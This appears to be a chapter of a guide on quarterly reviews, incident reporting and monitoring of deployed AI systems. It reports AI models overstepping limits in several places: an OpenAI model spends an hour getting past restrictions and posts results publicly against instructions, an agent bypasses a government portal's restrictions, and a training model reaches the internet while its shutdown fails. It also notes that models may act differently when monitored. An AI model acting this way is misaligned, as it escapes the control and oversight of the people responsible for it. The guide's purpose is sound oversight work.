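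The company needs to set a severity scale in advance. For the retailer, any exposure of personal information might count as serious, and a wrong refund under $50 as minor. The update should include near misses but count them on a separate line. Otherwise an owner can make a bad quarter look better by reporting a large loss as one of nine events, most of which harmed nobody. Leaders should already know about the most serious incidents, because those can't wait for a quarterly meeting.

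NIST also suggests reporting how long the organization takes to respond to and repair problems. An average repair time can mislead because it usually includes only finished repairs. If an owner fixed eight incidents in two days each and has left a ninth open for 41 days, the average is still two days. The age of the oldest open incident is a better number for a short update, and the owner can find it in a minute.

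### Changes since the last review

Leaders can use the list of changes to judge whether the results still apply to the system in use. The list should cover changes to the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards and users.

Some changes make a system riskier without affecting its test score. Suppose the retailer raised the agent's refund limit from $50 to $200 in April. The agent might fail just as often as before, but its worst mistakes would cost four times as much. An engineer may see this as a one-line edit to a settings file, and the head of legal may hear about it only through the update. Opening the agent to new users can have a similar effect. An agent that works well for shoppers may do badly with wholesale customers, whose contracts have different return rules.

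Changes also make results harder to explain. If the company replaced the model and raised the refund limit on the same day, an increase in failures could come from either change. The owner can separate their effects by testing the new model with the old limit. A change to the test needs its own note, because a stricter grader can raise the measured failure rate of an agent that hasn't changed.

A supplier can change a model or a search tool without anyone at the retailer editing anything, so NIST recommends monitoring third-party tools and components. The owner should record the supplier's version number at each test. If the supplier doesn't provide one, the owner should say so in the update.

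A busy team may edit an agent's instructions dozens of times in a quarter, and senior leaders don't need to hear about every corrected typo. A workable rule is to list every change that gave the agent new powers, gave new people access to it or weakened a safeguard, and to give only a count of the rest. It is better if the person who made an edit does not decide alone whether it belongs on the list.

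### How bad news softens on the way up

Most owners depend on other people for their information. A tester reports a problem to a team lead, who tells the owner, who tells the leaders, and each of them may make it sound slightly smaller.

Suppose a tester at the retailer writes, "The agent gave me another customer's address in 2 of 40 attempts." The team lead summarizes this as "some privacy weaknesses under hostile testing". The owner, with five minutes to speak, says "privacy testing is continuing, with no known customer impact". All three statements are accurate, but a leader who hears only the last one would have no reason to ask a question.

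Evidence for this kind of softening comes from outside AI. In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser reported experiments in which people passed on good news more readily than bad news, even to a stranger. They called the reluctance to share bad news the MUM effect. An owner has more reason to be reluctant than those participants did, because the bad news is about the owner's work and the audience includes their boss.

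Slides can make the problem worse, because a short heading can contradict the details under it. In January 2003, while the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers showed NASA managers slides about a piece of foam that had struck the shuttle's wing during launch. The title of one slide suggested that test data gave reason for confidence. Near the bottom, a line in small type gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches for the pieces used in the tests. Columbia broke apart on its return, and all seven astronauts died. The investigators later wrote that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realizing it was about a threat to life.

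The easiest remedy is to show leaders the tester's own words. Each quarter, the tester picks the worst finding and writes one or two sentences about it, which the owner may comment on but not edit. This removes two rounds of rewriting and takes almost no extra work. It won't help if the tester is also afraid to report bad news or had to rush the tests to meet the deadline, and someone independent still needs to check the figures.

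Counts are harder to soften than adjectives. When the template has a box for the numbers, the owner can't easily turn "2 of 40" into "some weaknesses". A colored status light makes softening easier, because the owner must reduce everything to one of three colors and can usually argue for amber.

### A one-page template

The template below uses the retailer's agent as an example. Each owner fills in every line each quarter, even if the answer is "none" or "we don't know", so that leaders can tell a good result from a missing one.

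| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| System, owner and version | Customer-service agent; Dana Reyes; version 14, in use since April 20 |
| What worries the owner most | The agent may be granting more refunds that it shouldn't, and each can now cost up to $200 |
| Main test | May 4, version 14, 500 new cases: 16 failed (3.2%). Last quarter: 10 of 500 (2.0%). At launch: 8 of 500 (1.6%). Limit: 3% |
| What the result means | Over the limit. Change since last quarter: +1.2 points (95% interval −0.8 to +3.2), so we can't yet tell whether the agent has become worse |
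| Worst group | Spanish: 7 of 50 failed (14%) |
| Live conversations | Staff read 300 of 400,000 and found no privacy violations. The true rate could still be about 1%, or 4,000 conversations |
| Not tested | Wholesale customers, who gained access on May 1. We have no test cases for them yet |
| Incidents | 9, up from 4: 1 serious, 8 minor. No near misses recorded. Found by the new monitor: 7; by staff: 1; by a customer: 1. Oldest still open: 41 days |
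| Changes | New model and a higher refund limit ($50 to $200) on April 20; wholesale access on May 1; 23 minor edits to instructions. No safeguards weakened |
| Tester's worst finding, unedited | "The agent gave me another customer's address in 2 of 40 attempts." |
| Action needed | Return to the $50 limit today (Reyes). Run versions 13 and 14 on the same 2,750 new cases by May 29 (Okafor) |

An owner can read the update aloud in about two minutes, which leaves three for questions. Filling it in takes longer, mostly because of the live conversations and the test.

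## How a fixed date gets evaluations run

Dana Reyes, who owns the retailer's agent in the template, has good reasons to put off most of the work behind that page. Wholesale customers expect access on May 1, and a sales manager will call her if they don't get it. If she moves the evaluation from Tuesday to the following Monday, nobody will complain, because the agent keeps answering questions and the old results still look fine. Each delay is sensible on its own, so a company can reach November with results from March without anyone having decided to stop testing.

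Product work usually has a deadline because somebody is waiting for it. A test before launch has to be finished by the launch date, but a repeat test on a system already in use has no such deadline, so the company has to set one.

Suppose the next review is on May 14. When the notice arrives in mid-April, Reyes sees that she will need a failure rate for the new version. Grading 500 cases at two minutes each takes about 17 hours, and she has nobody to do it. Until now, her requests for a grader have lost out to the product team's requests. Now she can tell her manager that on May 14 the chief executive will see either a number or the words "not run". The manager can lend her someone for two days or help explain the gap. If he refuses, she writes "not run: no staff to grade it", and the question goes to people who control both teams' budgets. She can make the same argument for computing time.

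A fixed review date gets evaluations run partly because system owners would be embarrassed to have no results to show. It may matter more that the date gives them grounds to ask for resources, since many would happily run their tests if someone provided the means.

### What the date depends on

A fixed date won't get evaluations run if leaders don't notice when results are missing. The template has eleven lines per system, so a review of twenty systems has 220, and a blank is easy to miss. Whoever runs the meeting can fix this in a minute by opening with a list of the missing results.

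The company also has to name the required tests beforehand. Otherwise, whatever tests the owner managed to run count as the evaluation, and leadership has no basis for saying that one is missing. The end of one review is a convenient time to agree on the tests for the next.

The notes should record each missing test, the reason, and how many quarters in a row it has been missing. One miss is understandable, but after three quarters the company has in effect decided not to run the test, and the leaders should either say so or fund it.

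*X-RAI* (Nagbøl and Müller, 2020) describes how the Danish Business Authority, a government agency, evaluates the machine-learning models that help its caseworkers make decisions. Before a model goes live, staff complete an evaluation plan that sets the date of the first evaluation meeting, how often they expect to meet after that, and who will attend. The plan also covers who will produce the test data, how much time and money that will take, and what counts as success or failure. A steering committee uses the plan to decide whether to launch, so the people who want the model learn what evaluating it will require while they can still decide against it.

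Before each meeting, a specialist responsible for the model fills in part of a second form, giving the date and result of the last evaluation and the number of cases processed in the current one. This makes a gap in the evaluations hard to hide. A caseworker who would normally do the model's task checks its classifications. The group then decides whether to keep using the model, retrain it or shut it down.

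By 2020, the agency had tried the plan on eight models and the meeting form five times on three of them. Some models may not have been due for a meeting yet, so the difference doesn't show that anyone skipped one. The agency had made the procedure mandatory for every model from its machine-learning lab, which Nagbøl and Müller count as successful adoption. But they helped design the procedure, and they don't compare it with what would have happened without scheduled meetings. *X-RAI* (2024) presents a later version of the framework, after six years of collaboration between the agency and the IT University of Copenhagen.

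The Danish plan sets a separate schedule for each model and includes a question about upcoming busy periods. This suits an agency whose caseworkers have to do the checking. A company-wide quarterly date makes less allowance for people's workloads, but it is easier to remember and harder for one owner to renegotiate.

### Anthropic's three days

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, set a three-month interval for evaluations. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. It said the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation, the prompting and other techniques testers use to bring out everything a model can do. The next version of the policy clarified how to measure the interval and lengthened it to six months, to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

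This concern is reasonable because weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so a rushed test for dangerous abilities tends to understate the danger. In the same disclosure, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including letting a model try several times and counting its best answer, and prompting it to reason in writing before answering. Anthropic did not blame the deadline for these omissions, and it judged that all the shortfalls posed minimal risk.

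Still, doubling the interval was a large response to a three-day delay. Anthropic could have kept the three-month date and allowed short extensions with a written reason. That would have protected the quality of a late test without making later tests less frequent. But a full round of tests for catastrophic risks is a lot of work, and six months may have been more realistic.

The episode is also some evidence that the date mattered to people, since a company that ignored its own deadlines would probably not have counted the days.

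### Anthropic's dated safety goals

Anthropic has since tried a different kind of deadline in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic (2026) hopes the target dates will push it to get the work done, as it believes its older policy did with earlier protections against misuse and theft of its models. The Roadmap has a public change log, so outsiders can follow what happened to each date.

| Goal | Original target | What happened by October 19, 2026 |
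|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29. Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Begin ambitious "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Anthropic announced on April 2 that it had started two |
| Complete the first phase of a highly secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
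| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
| Make checks that training follows Claude's constitution more systematic | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bug hunters do | January 1, 2027 | Achieved on October 6, almost three months early |

Anthropic also considers a policy framework that it published in July to have met its goal of writing a roadmap for policymakers.

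The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. When Anthropic set it in February, it had only "moderate confidence" of reaching it, and it specified in advance that its own findings had to be more substantial overall than those from its bug bounties. Anthropic judged that its automated system passed that test. The date may have helped, but the company already had an obvious interest in finding jailbreaks quickly, and nobody can say when it would have built the system without a target.

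Anthropic postponed the May date ten days before it fell due. It explained that it had put the staff and other resources on a broader list of security improvements, which it expected to reduce risk more. Leaders at a quarterly review should want to hear this kind of explanation rather than "we ran out of time," because it shows what the company gained from the delay.

The constitution goal, which combined several commitments, had a less clear outcome. The constitution is Anthropic's description of the character and principles it wants Claude to have. Anthropic kept the public text up to date and made interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, an important part of its assessments. It also tested its own arguments about Claude's alignment, but less extensively than it had intended. In the log entry that retired the goal, published 18 days after the target date, Anthropic promised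 to think more about which alignment goals are most effective. An outsider could fairly call the result a partial miss, although Anthropic doesn't call it a miss.

Part of that goal was a recurring check, the closest of these projects to a quarterly evaluation. Anthropic looked through a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later run on another sample also found nothing.

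A date can also let outsiders know that a decision was made. Anthropic had promised that, within six weeks of finishing the report, it would either publish a new data retention goal or announce that it wasn't setting one. It announced that it wasn't, saying that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. Outsiders can't check those processes.

### When a requirement is out of reach

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues that dates and requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the older policy with getting models protected against jailbreaks for certain weapons-related uses. This required help from busy people in many departments, and he doubts that the company would have managed it without something like the policy. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

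Karnofsky objects to the old policy's requirements for more capable models. The policy required safeguards that would keep risk low, whether or not Anthropic could build them in time. Karnofsky thought the security required at the higher levels could not be achieved in time unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or did something equally drastic. This gave Anthropic a reason not to conclude that a model had reached those levels, which in his view distorted the company's planning and its assessment of risk.

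The same thing can happen on a small scale. If the retailer demanded proof that none of its agent's 400,000 conversations contained a privacy violation, Reyes could not supply it and would soon be arguing about what counts as a violation.

Williams and Freund, who write for the AI governance research organization GovAI, accept much of this case in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it won't keep. But they think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They were less worried about this than some other critics, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also note that the change made some people trust Anthropic less, since many had understood the commitment as binding.

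They object that the Roadmap's goals are not binding and that Anthropic both sets them and judges its own progress. They suggest Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for those goals.

Karnofsky seems right that impossible requirements invite evasion, but a company that chooses its own targets can use "achievable" to justify easy ones. A quarterly review can partly avoid this dilemma by requiring owners to run a test without requiring a particular result. Running the test is nearly always possible, and an owner who reports a bad number has still met the deadline. A company could also adapt Williams and Freund's suggestion by reserving a fixed number of staff hours for evaluations each quarter, so that owners don't have to argue for the time repeatedly.

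### Quarterly reviews in the US government

The best evidence on quarterly reviews comes from US federal agencies, which have spent three decades trying to get managers to use data on how well their programs work. The Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA) of 1993 required agencies to write plans and report on their progress. The Bush administration added a scorecard for individual programs in 2002, and the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010 introduced quarterly reviews.

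The reviews cover a short list of priority goals, each with a named leader. Under guidance from the White House (2025), each agency's head and chief operating officer must review progress on every priority goal with the goal leaders or their deputies at least once a quarter. A review of AI systems is quite similar, with systems in place of goals and system owners in place of goal leaders.

Donald Moynihan and Alexander Kroll, who study public administration, tested whether managers who were more involved in the new routines also reported using performance data more. An early version of their work, *A Performance Management Reform That Works?* (2014), used a 2012 survey of federal employees by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which evaluates agencies for Congress. The analysis controlled for other differences, including which agency a manager worked for.

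*Performance Management Routines That Work?* (Moynihan and Kroll, 2015) analyzed GAO surveys of managers from 2007 and 2012–13, according to a summary by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016). It looked at four uses of data: measuring performance, running programs, solving problems and managing employees. Quarterly reviews were significantly related to purposeful use of data, as were priority goals and goals shared between agencies. The 2007 survey, which predated the 2010 law, showed no similar results. Well-run reviews were also associated with more use of data than poorly run ones.

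Kroll and Moynihan (2021), in *Tools of Control?*, extended the comparison to four surveys over 17 years and again linked the 2010 law to more purposeful use of data. GAO sent the last of these surveys to 4,395 managers and supervisors, and about 67% (roughly 2,900) responded.

An obvious weakness of these studies is that managers described their own behavior. The GAO's *Survey of Organizational Performance and Management Issues* asks a random sample of mid- and upper-level managers about their "experiences and perceptions". A manager who likes data may go to more reviews and also use more data, without the reviews causing the use. Controlling for the agency removes the effect of an unusually enthusiastic agency head, but not differences in enthusiasm between managers in the same agency. A statistically significant relationship can also be small.

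Evidence from the earlier reforms helps a little with this problem. If enthusiastic managers simply said yes to everything, those involved in the older routines should also have reported using more data, but studies using the same method found no such benefit. The 2010 routines probably differed in some way, but the quarterly meetings were introduced along with clearer goals, and a survey can't fully separate their effects.

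Moynihan explains in Government Executive (2021) that the older reforms created routines for reporting data, and that agencies supplied the data and did little else. The reporting deadline got people to produce numbers, but getting them to use the numbers seems to have required something more, plausibly regular discussion with senior leaders. An AI company that only collects owner updates by email each quarter might get its evaluations run and learn almost nothing from them.

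GAO found that nearly all of the 22 agencies holding the reviews in person reported a positive effect on progress toward their goals. This is weak evidence, because officials were judging meetings that the law required them to hold. GAO's *Managing for Results* is more useful on what sustains the benefits, which agencies said last only with continuing commitment from leaders, an established process, and participants who can see the value of attending.

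*Delivering Better Results Using Frequent, Data-Driven Reviews*, an official account of the practice, describes quarterly reviews in which the Treasury Department's deputy secretary discusses both performance and budget with each bureau. A bureau that lacks a result because it lacks money can therefore raise both problems with the same person. An AI company could do the same by including someone in its reviews who can assign graders and computing time on the spot.

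The federal quarterly reviews were interrupted in 2017 even though the law required them. After a change of president, new budget-office guidance removed the priority status of the existing goals. GAO reported that this stopped the reviews until agencies published new goals. The law was still in force, but the reviews depended on a list of priority goals that no longer existed. A company's review is even easier to stop, because a new chief executive can simply cancel it.

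### Choosing presenters at random

A large company doesn't have time to hear from every owner. If it announces in advance which owners will speak, the others have less reason to finish their tests.

One remedy is to require a written update from every owner and draw the speakers at random when the meeting begins. Suppose a company has 60 systems and time to discuss 20 at the meeting. Each owner has a one-in-three chance of speaking, so all 60 have some reason to prepare. The draw has to happen after the deadline for written updates, because if it happened a week earlier, the 40 owners who weren't chosen would have less reason to prepare.

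If presenters are chosen only by chance, the probability that an owner is never drawn in four quarters is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, so around 12 of the 60 would go a year without presenting. That is fine for a tool that formats expense reports but not for an agent that can edit the company's code. Owners of the riskiest systems should present every quarter, and only the rest should be drawn at random. Some owners will also skip their evaluations because they have a two-in-three chance of not being drawn, so the list of missing results should still cover everyone.

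### How a deadline can spoil the testing

Deadlines change which tests people run, sometimes for the worse. An owner with two weeks left will choose a test that takes one week. Suppose Reyes can run her 500 standard cases in a few days, while a proper test with wholesale customers needs new cases, contract data and about six weeks. Every quarter, she will have only the standard test ready. She may also shrink a test to fit the deadline, which would make the result much less certain.

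According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, GAO found that teams responsible for goals shared by several US agencies reported on milestones every quarter but were still struggling to develop performance measures. A milestone such as "working group established" is much easier to have ready by a given date than a performance measure.

The remedy is to choose tests based on what leaders need to know, then give the slow ones their own start dates. For example, the notes from the May review might list the wholesale test with a start date of June 1 and results due at the August review. Until then, "in progress, 200 of 500 cases graded" is an acceptable answer. Leaders should also give an owner a few more days if the time will clearly improve the test and the notes record the delay, conditions that Anthropic's late round would have met.

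Deadlines also bunch work together. Suppose twenty owners each need 92 hours of grading, the time a careful comparison of the retailer's agent would take by hand. If everyone waits for the last two weeks, the company needs 23 full-time graders to cover the 1,840 hours. If the work is spread over twelve weeks, it needs about four. An owner who waits may also find a fault the day before the meeting, with time to report it but not to investigate.

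A company can avoid this by giving each system its own testing window during the quarter while keeping one date for the meeting. But a test from the second week is then about ten weeks old when leaders hear about it. That is usually acceptable if the system hasn't changed. If it has changed in an important way, the owner should rerun at least a short version of the test before the meeting. The organizer should also rotate the windows so that the same owner doesn't always have the oldest results.

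The third problem, which develops more slowly, is that tests can stay on the list after they stop being useful, because rerunning a test is easier than asking whether it is still informative. An agent that has passed the same 100 easy cases for six quarters will probably pass them again, and the owner could have spent that time on the wholesale test.

Reuel and colleagues suggest that whoever maintains an evaluation should name in advance the events that would make them reconsider it. Their examples include changes to the system, scores so high that the test no longer separates good systems from better ones, and test material leaking into training data. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, argues that keeping assurance up to date does not require constantly rerunning every test. Senior leaders can therefore ask for a current answer to each important question at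 a quarterly review, and the owner can sometimes give it by explaining why an old result still holds.

A test that finds nothing may still be working and useful, however. Anthropic ended its routine check of training data, which had been finding nothing, because other reviews already covered the same ground, and it later ran the check again to make sure. If the retailer would discover a privacy leak only through its monthly reading of conversations, it should keep reading them even after a long run of clean results.

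The owner can find out whether a test that finds no problems still works by planting faults in the material it checks. Reyes might slip ten made-up conversations with obvious privacy violations into the 300 her staff read. If they catch all ten, a clean result for the real conversations is more credible, but if they catch only four, she should fix the check before anyone discusses dropping it.

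## What can go wrong between two reviews

Suppose that on May 20, six days after the retailer's quarterly review, the supplier updates the model behind the customer-service agent. The new version occasionally gives a customer somebody else's address. The next review is on August 13. If the retailer checks for this kind of fault only in the quarterly test, the agent can leak addresses for almost three months, or longer if the August test misses it.

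### How long a fault can last

If reviews come every T days and a fault starts at a random time, the next review is on average T/2 days away. If each review catches the fault with probability p, it takes 1/p reviews on average to find it, and each one after the first adds T days:

expected delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

When reviews are 91 days apart, a fault is found after about 46 days on average if reviews always catch it, and after about 137 days if they catch it half the time. The retailer's agent has about 4,400 conversations a day. If it leaks an address in one conversation out of a thousand, it will leak about 200 addresses in 46 days and about 600 in 137.

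The same formula works for more frequent checks:

| Chance that each check catches the fault | Every 91 days | Every 30 days | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46 days | 15 days | Half a day |
| 50% | 137 days | 45 days | 1.5 days |
| 10% | 865 days | 285 days | 9.5 days |

On these figures, a poor daily check beats a perfect quarterly one. But the formula holds only if each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. Often it doesn't, because a test that missed a fault once tends to miss it again. If the agent leaks addresses only when two customers share a surname, and no test case includes two such customers, the test will miss the leak every time it runs.

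Faults can last much longer than a test's average detection rate suggests if some are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of all faults are easy to catch and half are hard, and at each quarterly review a test has a 90% chance of catching each easy fault and a 10% chance of catching each hard one. The average detection rate is 50%, which suggests an average delay of 137 days. But the easy faults last about 56 days on average and the hard ones about 865, so the average delay is about 460 days. A fault the test can't detect will remain however many reviews take place.

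OpenAI paused staff access to a long-running model because it failed in new ways. In one case, which OpenAI reported in July 2026, staff had told the model to post some results only on the company's Slack. The model spent about an hour trying to get past its restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and then also posted the results publicly. A ten-minute test would have missed this behavior, however often the company ran it.

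OpenAI found that doing better on the tests it built from such failures led to safer behavior in real use. It also replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But the replay used failures OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch unfamiliar ones.

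### Results for a version no longer in use

A correct result also goes out of date when the system changes. Public announcements give only a minimum count of these changes, since companies can change instructions, tools and safeguards without announcing it.

If OpenAI had held quarterly reviews on August 6 and November 5, 2026, leaders who relied on the August review would have missed two changes in the risk status of Astra, an unreleased model. On August 7, OpenAI found that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that the model met its Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

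Anthropic has changed its rules more often than quarterly reviews occur. It issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, about one every 34 days. In June it also released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

For a company that buys its AI, the supplier's schedule matters most. If the supplier replaces the model every 45 days, the version the owner tests stays in use for about 23 more days on average. For the rest of the quarter, about three-quarters of the time, the newest quarterly result describes a model that customers no longer use. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, the result is out of date about a quarter of the time. The old result may still be a fair guide if the versions are similar, but the owner can't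 know that without testing the new one.

### Deadlines in days and hours

Serious incidents can't wait for the next quarterly review, and some laws now set deadlines for reporting them. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

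If a company discovers an incident on a random day, the chance that a quarterly review falls within the next 15 days is about 16%, and within the next 72 hours about 3%. A developer that waited for the review to report it would therefore usually break the law. The retailer has no such duty under these two laws, but its customers would still want to know about a leaked address before August.

A reporting deadline helps only once the company knows about the incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). That delay is as long as the gap between two quarterly reviews. Either OpenAI was slow to detect the breach, or it knew earlier and was slow to tell the people affected. OpenAI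 found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice halted work on its most advanced models in 2026 because of incidents. The first halt followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

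OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. Astra had played no part in the break-in, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out, but OpenAI now had separate evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities.

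In the same announcement, OpenAI described a new rule for its most urgent alerts. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is sensible because the teams pause the activity when they are unsure, and they don't have to find a senior executive first.

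The rule soon faced a real case. On September 20, a research model in training gained limited internet access, which it was not supposed to have, and contacted a public chatbot. TechSpot gives the timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 15 minutes | The monitoring system raised an alert |
| 3 minutes later | A person acknowledged it |
| After that | The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued |
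| About 2.5 hours later | Somebody stopped the run by hand |

The alert came well within the 30-minute target, but stopping the system took about five times as long as the August rule allowed. Monitoring has limited use if the people who receive the alert can't quickly turn the system off.

OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. According to a company statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI therefore later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed a fix and done more adversarial testing.

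The date of that wider decision is less clear. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents on Friday, September 25. But Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that work resumed on October 1 after an 11-day suspension, which puts the start on September 20. If Condon's date is right, other runs may have continued for five days after the company learned that one of its main assumptions was false.

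OpenAI decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, its frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Condon reports that the company expects to have to pause again as other problems emerge.

### Monitoring between reviews

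Monitoring means checking a system while people use it, either continuously or at short intervals. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4, gives the broadest account of why this is difficult. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It collects difficulties that practitioners mentioned but doesn't measure how common they are. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, so some of the tools that participants said were missing may exist by now.

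Several of the difficulties would be familiar to Reyes:

- **Drift.** The agent's performance can decline because customers start asking different things. In December, many of them want to return gifts they didn't buy.
- **Missing right answers.** A monitor can't tell whether a refund was correct until the coat arrives at the warehouse, or doesn't.
- **Scattered logs.** The conversation, the payment and the returned goods are in three different systems, and somebody has to connect them.
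- **Rapid releases.** Suppliers add features before the company has worked out how to monitor them.
- **Cost.** Participants worried about the price of computing and of human reviewers. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

False alarms account for much of the work people do in monitoring. Suppose one in 2,000 of the agent's conversations contains a privacy violation, which is about two a day. A monitor that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations will produce about 24 alerts a day, of which 22 are false. Checking them at five minutes each takes a person two hours a day. After a month, the person may start to close alerts without reading them.

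Monitoring can also miss the same problems as the quarterly test, since a model may behave well when it detects either one. Rao and colleagues cite this concern. OpenAI's system reads models' written reasoning, among other things, but research cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) shows that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI told Fortune that it had designed its training to reduce this risk. Its monitors also check how models use their tools, which seems sensible.

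These problems make monitoring less reliable than the last column of the delay table suggests, but it is still the only realistic way to find most serious faults within hours. An owner can reduce the shared blind spots by using different methods, such as an automatic monitor for leaked addresses, a weekly comparison of refunds with returned goods, and an easy way for customers to complain.

### Who hears about an incident, and how soon

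One workshop participant told NIST it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. A company can settle this in advance with severity levels, each with a named person who acts and a time limit for telling others. The retailer's might look like this:

| Level | Example | Who acts | Who hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | The agent gives out a customer's address | The engineer on duty cuts off its access to customer records immediately | Reyes and the heads of security and legal within an hour; the chief executive the same day |
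| Moderate | The agent grants dozens of wrong refunds in a day | Reyes lowers the refund limit that day | The head of product by the next day |
| Minor | One wrong refund under $50 | Reyes's team corrects it | Senior leaders, as part of the count at the quarterly review |

In a serious incident, the engineer has to be able to contact the heads of security and legal directly. News that goes through a team lead and then Reyes can arrive late or softened, and it won't arrive at all if Reyes is on a plane. Someone other than the owner should also be able to raise the severity level, since the owner has an obvious reason to rate a leak as moderate.

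When nobody is sure of the level, the company should use the higher one. This causes little disruption for the retailer, because an hour without access to customer records affects about 180 conversations and human staff can take the urgent ones. It is harder for an AI developer. OpenAI admits that its new security requirements have come at great cost and delayed its research. A developer therefore has more reason to invest in telling false alarms from real ones quickly.

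### Off-cycle reviews

The people on duty are responsible for stopping a fault, but some events also raise questions that need a meeting, such as whether the agent should get its access back and whether other systems have the same weakness. An off-cycle review brings the relevant people together within days to answer these questions.

Anthropic has a published rule of this kind. Besides its regular Risk Reports, it must publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations:

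- when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose severe risks it has already analyzed in public
- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than all the models it has analyzed, either from acting on unintended goals in high-stakes settings or from automating research

The internal rule matters more here, because without it outsiders might not learn about the model until the next Risk Report, up to six months later. But the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the model is riskier, which can be after staff start using it. If staff start using it on June 1 and Anthropic makes that determination on June 20, the analysis is due on July 20, seven weeks after first use.

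Thirty days is reasonable for a public document but too long to wait for an internal meeting. A better approach is to restrict a system on preliminary evidence and finish the analysis afterwards, as OpenAI did with Astra. The company required extra monitoring once it found that the model might be critical, and took another 25 days to reach a firmer conclusion.

The retailer could hold an off-cycle review after any serious incident, when a monitored figure crosses its limit, or when the agent gets a new model, new powers or a new group of users. On April 20, the agent got a new model and a refund limit of $200, and Reyes didn't test the combination until May 4. A fifteen-minute conversation on April 20 might have kept the limit at $50 until she had the results. Instead, the question reached senior leaders 24 days later, on May 14.

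Too many triggers would defeat the purpose of off-cycle reviews. If a company has 60 systems and each has two changes a quarter that trigger a review, it will hold 120 off-cycle reviews a quarter, or about two every working day. Most of them should involve only the system's owner and two or three people who know the system, with senior leaders joining for serious incidents and the riskiest changes.

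### What is left for the quarterly meeting

Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether to monitor on a schedule or in response to events, and one suggested "maybe both". Both are necessary, because an event can trigger a review only if somebody notices it, and some problems never produce a noticeable event.

The obvious risk is a gradual decline, which may never cross a daily limit and may show up only when reviewers compare the system's current performance with its performance at launch.

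Small incidents can also add up. Suppose the agent wrongly refunds 60 customers about $40 each in a quarter. That is fewer than five a week, and Reyes's team corrects and closes each one. At the quarterly review, somebody may notice that 45 of the 60 refunds involved the word "damaged", which the agent interprets too generously. The money is trivial, but the same misunderstanding would be expensive with wholesale orders.

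The best reason to bring all the owners together is to find patterns that none of them could see from their own figures. Suppose a company has 20 systems, each with a normal 5% chance per quarter of a certain kind of privacy leak. The company should expect an average of one leak a quarter, and the owner of the affected system will probably treat it as bad luck. If the systems are independent, four or more would leak in fewer than 2% of quarters, so leaders who hear about four leaks should look for a common cause, such as an update to a model that all four systems use.

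The quarterly meeting is also a good time to check the safeguards that operate between reviews. Leaders can ask how long it took to stop a system after the last serious alert, how many alerts were false, and when somebody last tested the off switch. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed during an incident, and a drill in August might have revealed the problem beforehand.

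## What senior leaders learn and whether they act on it

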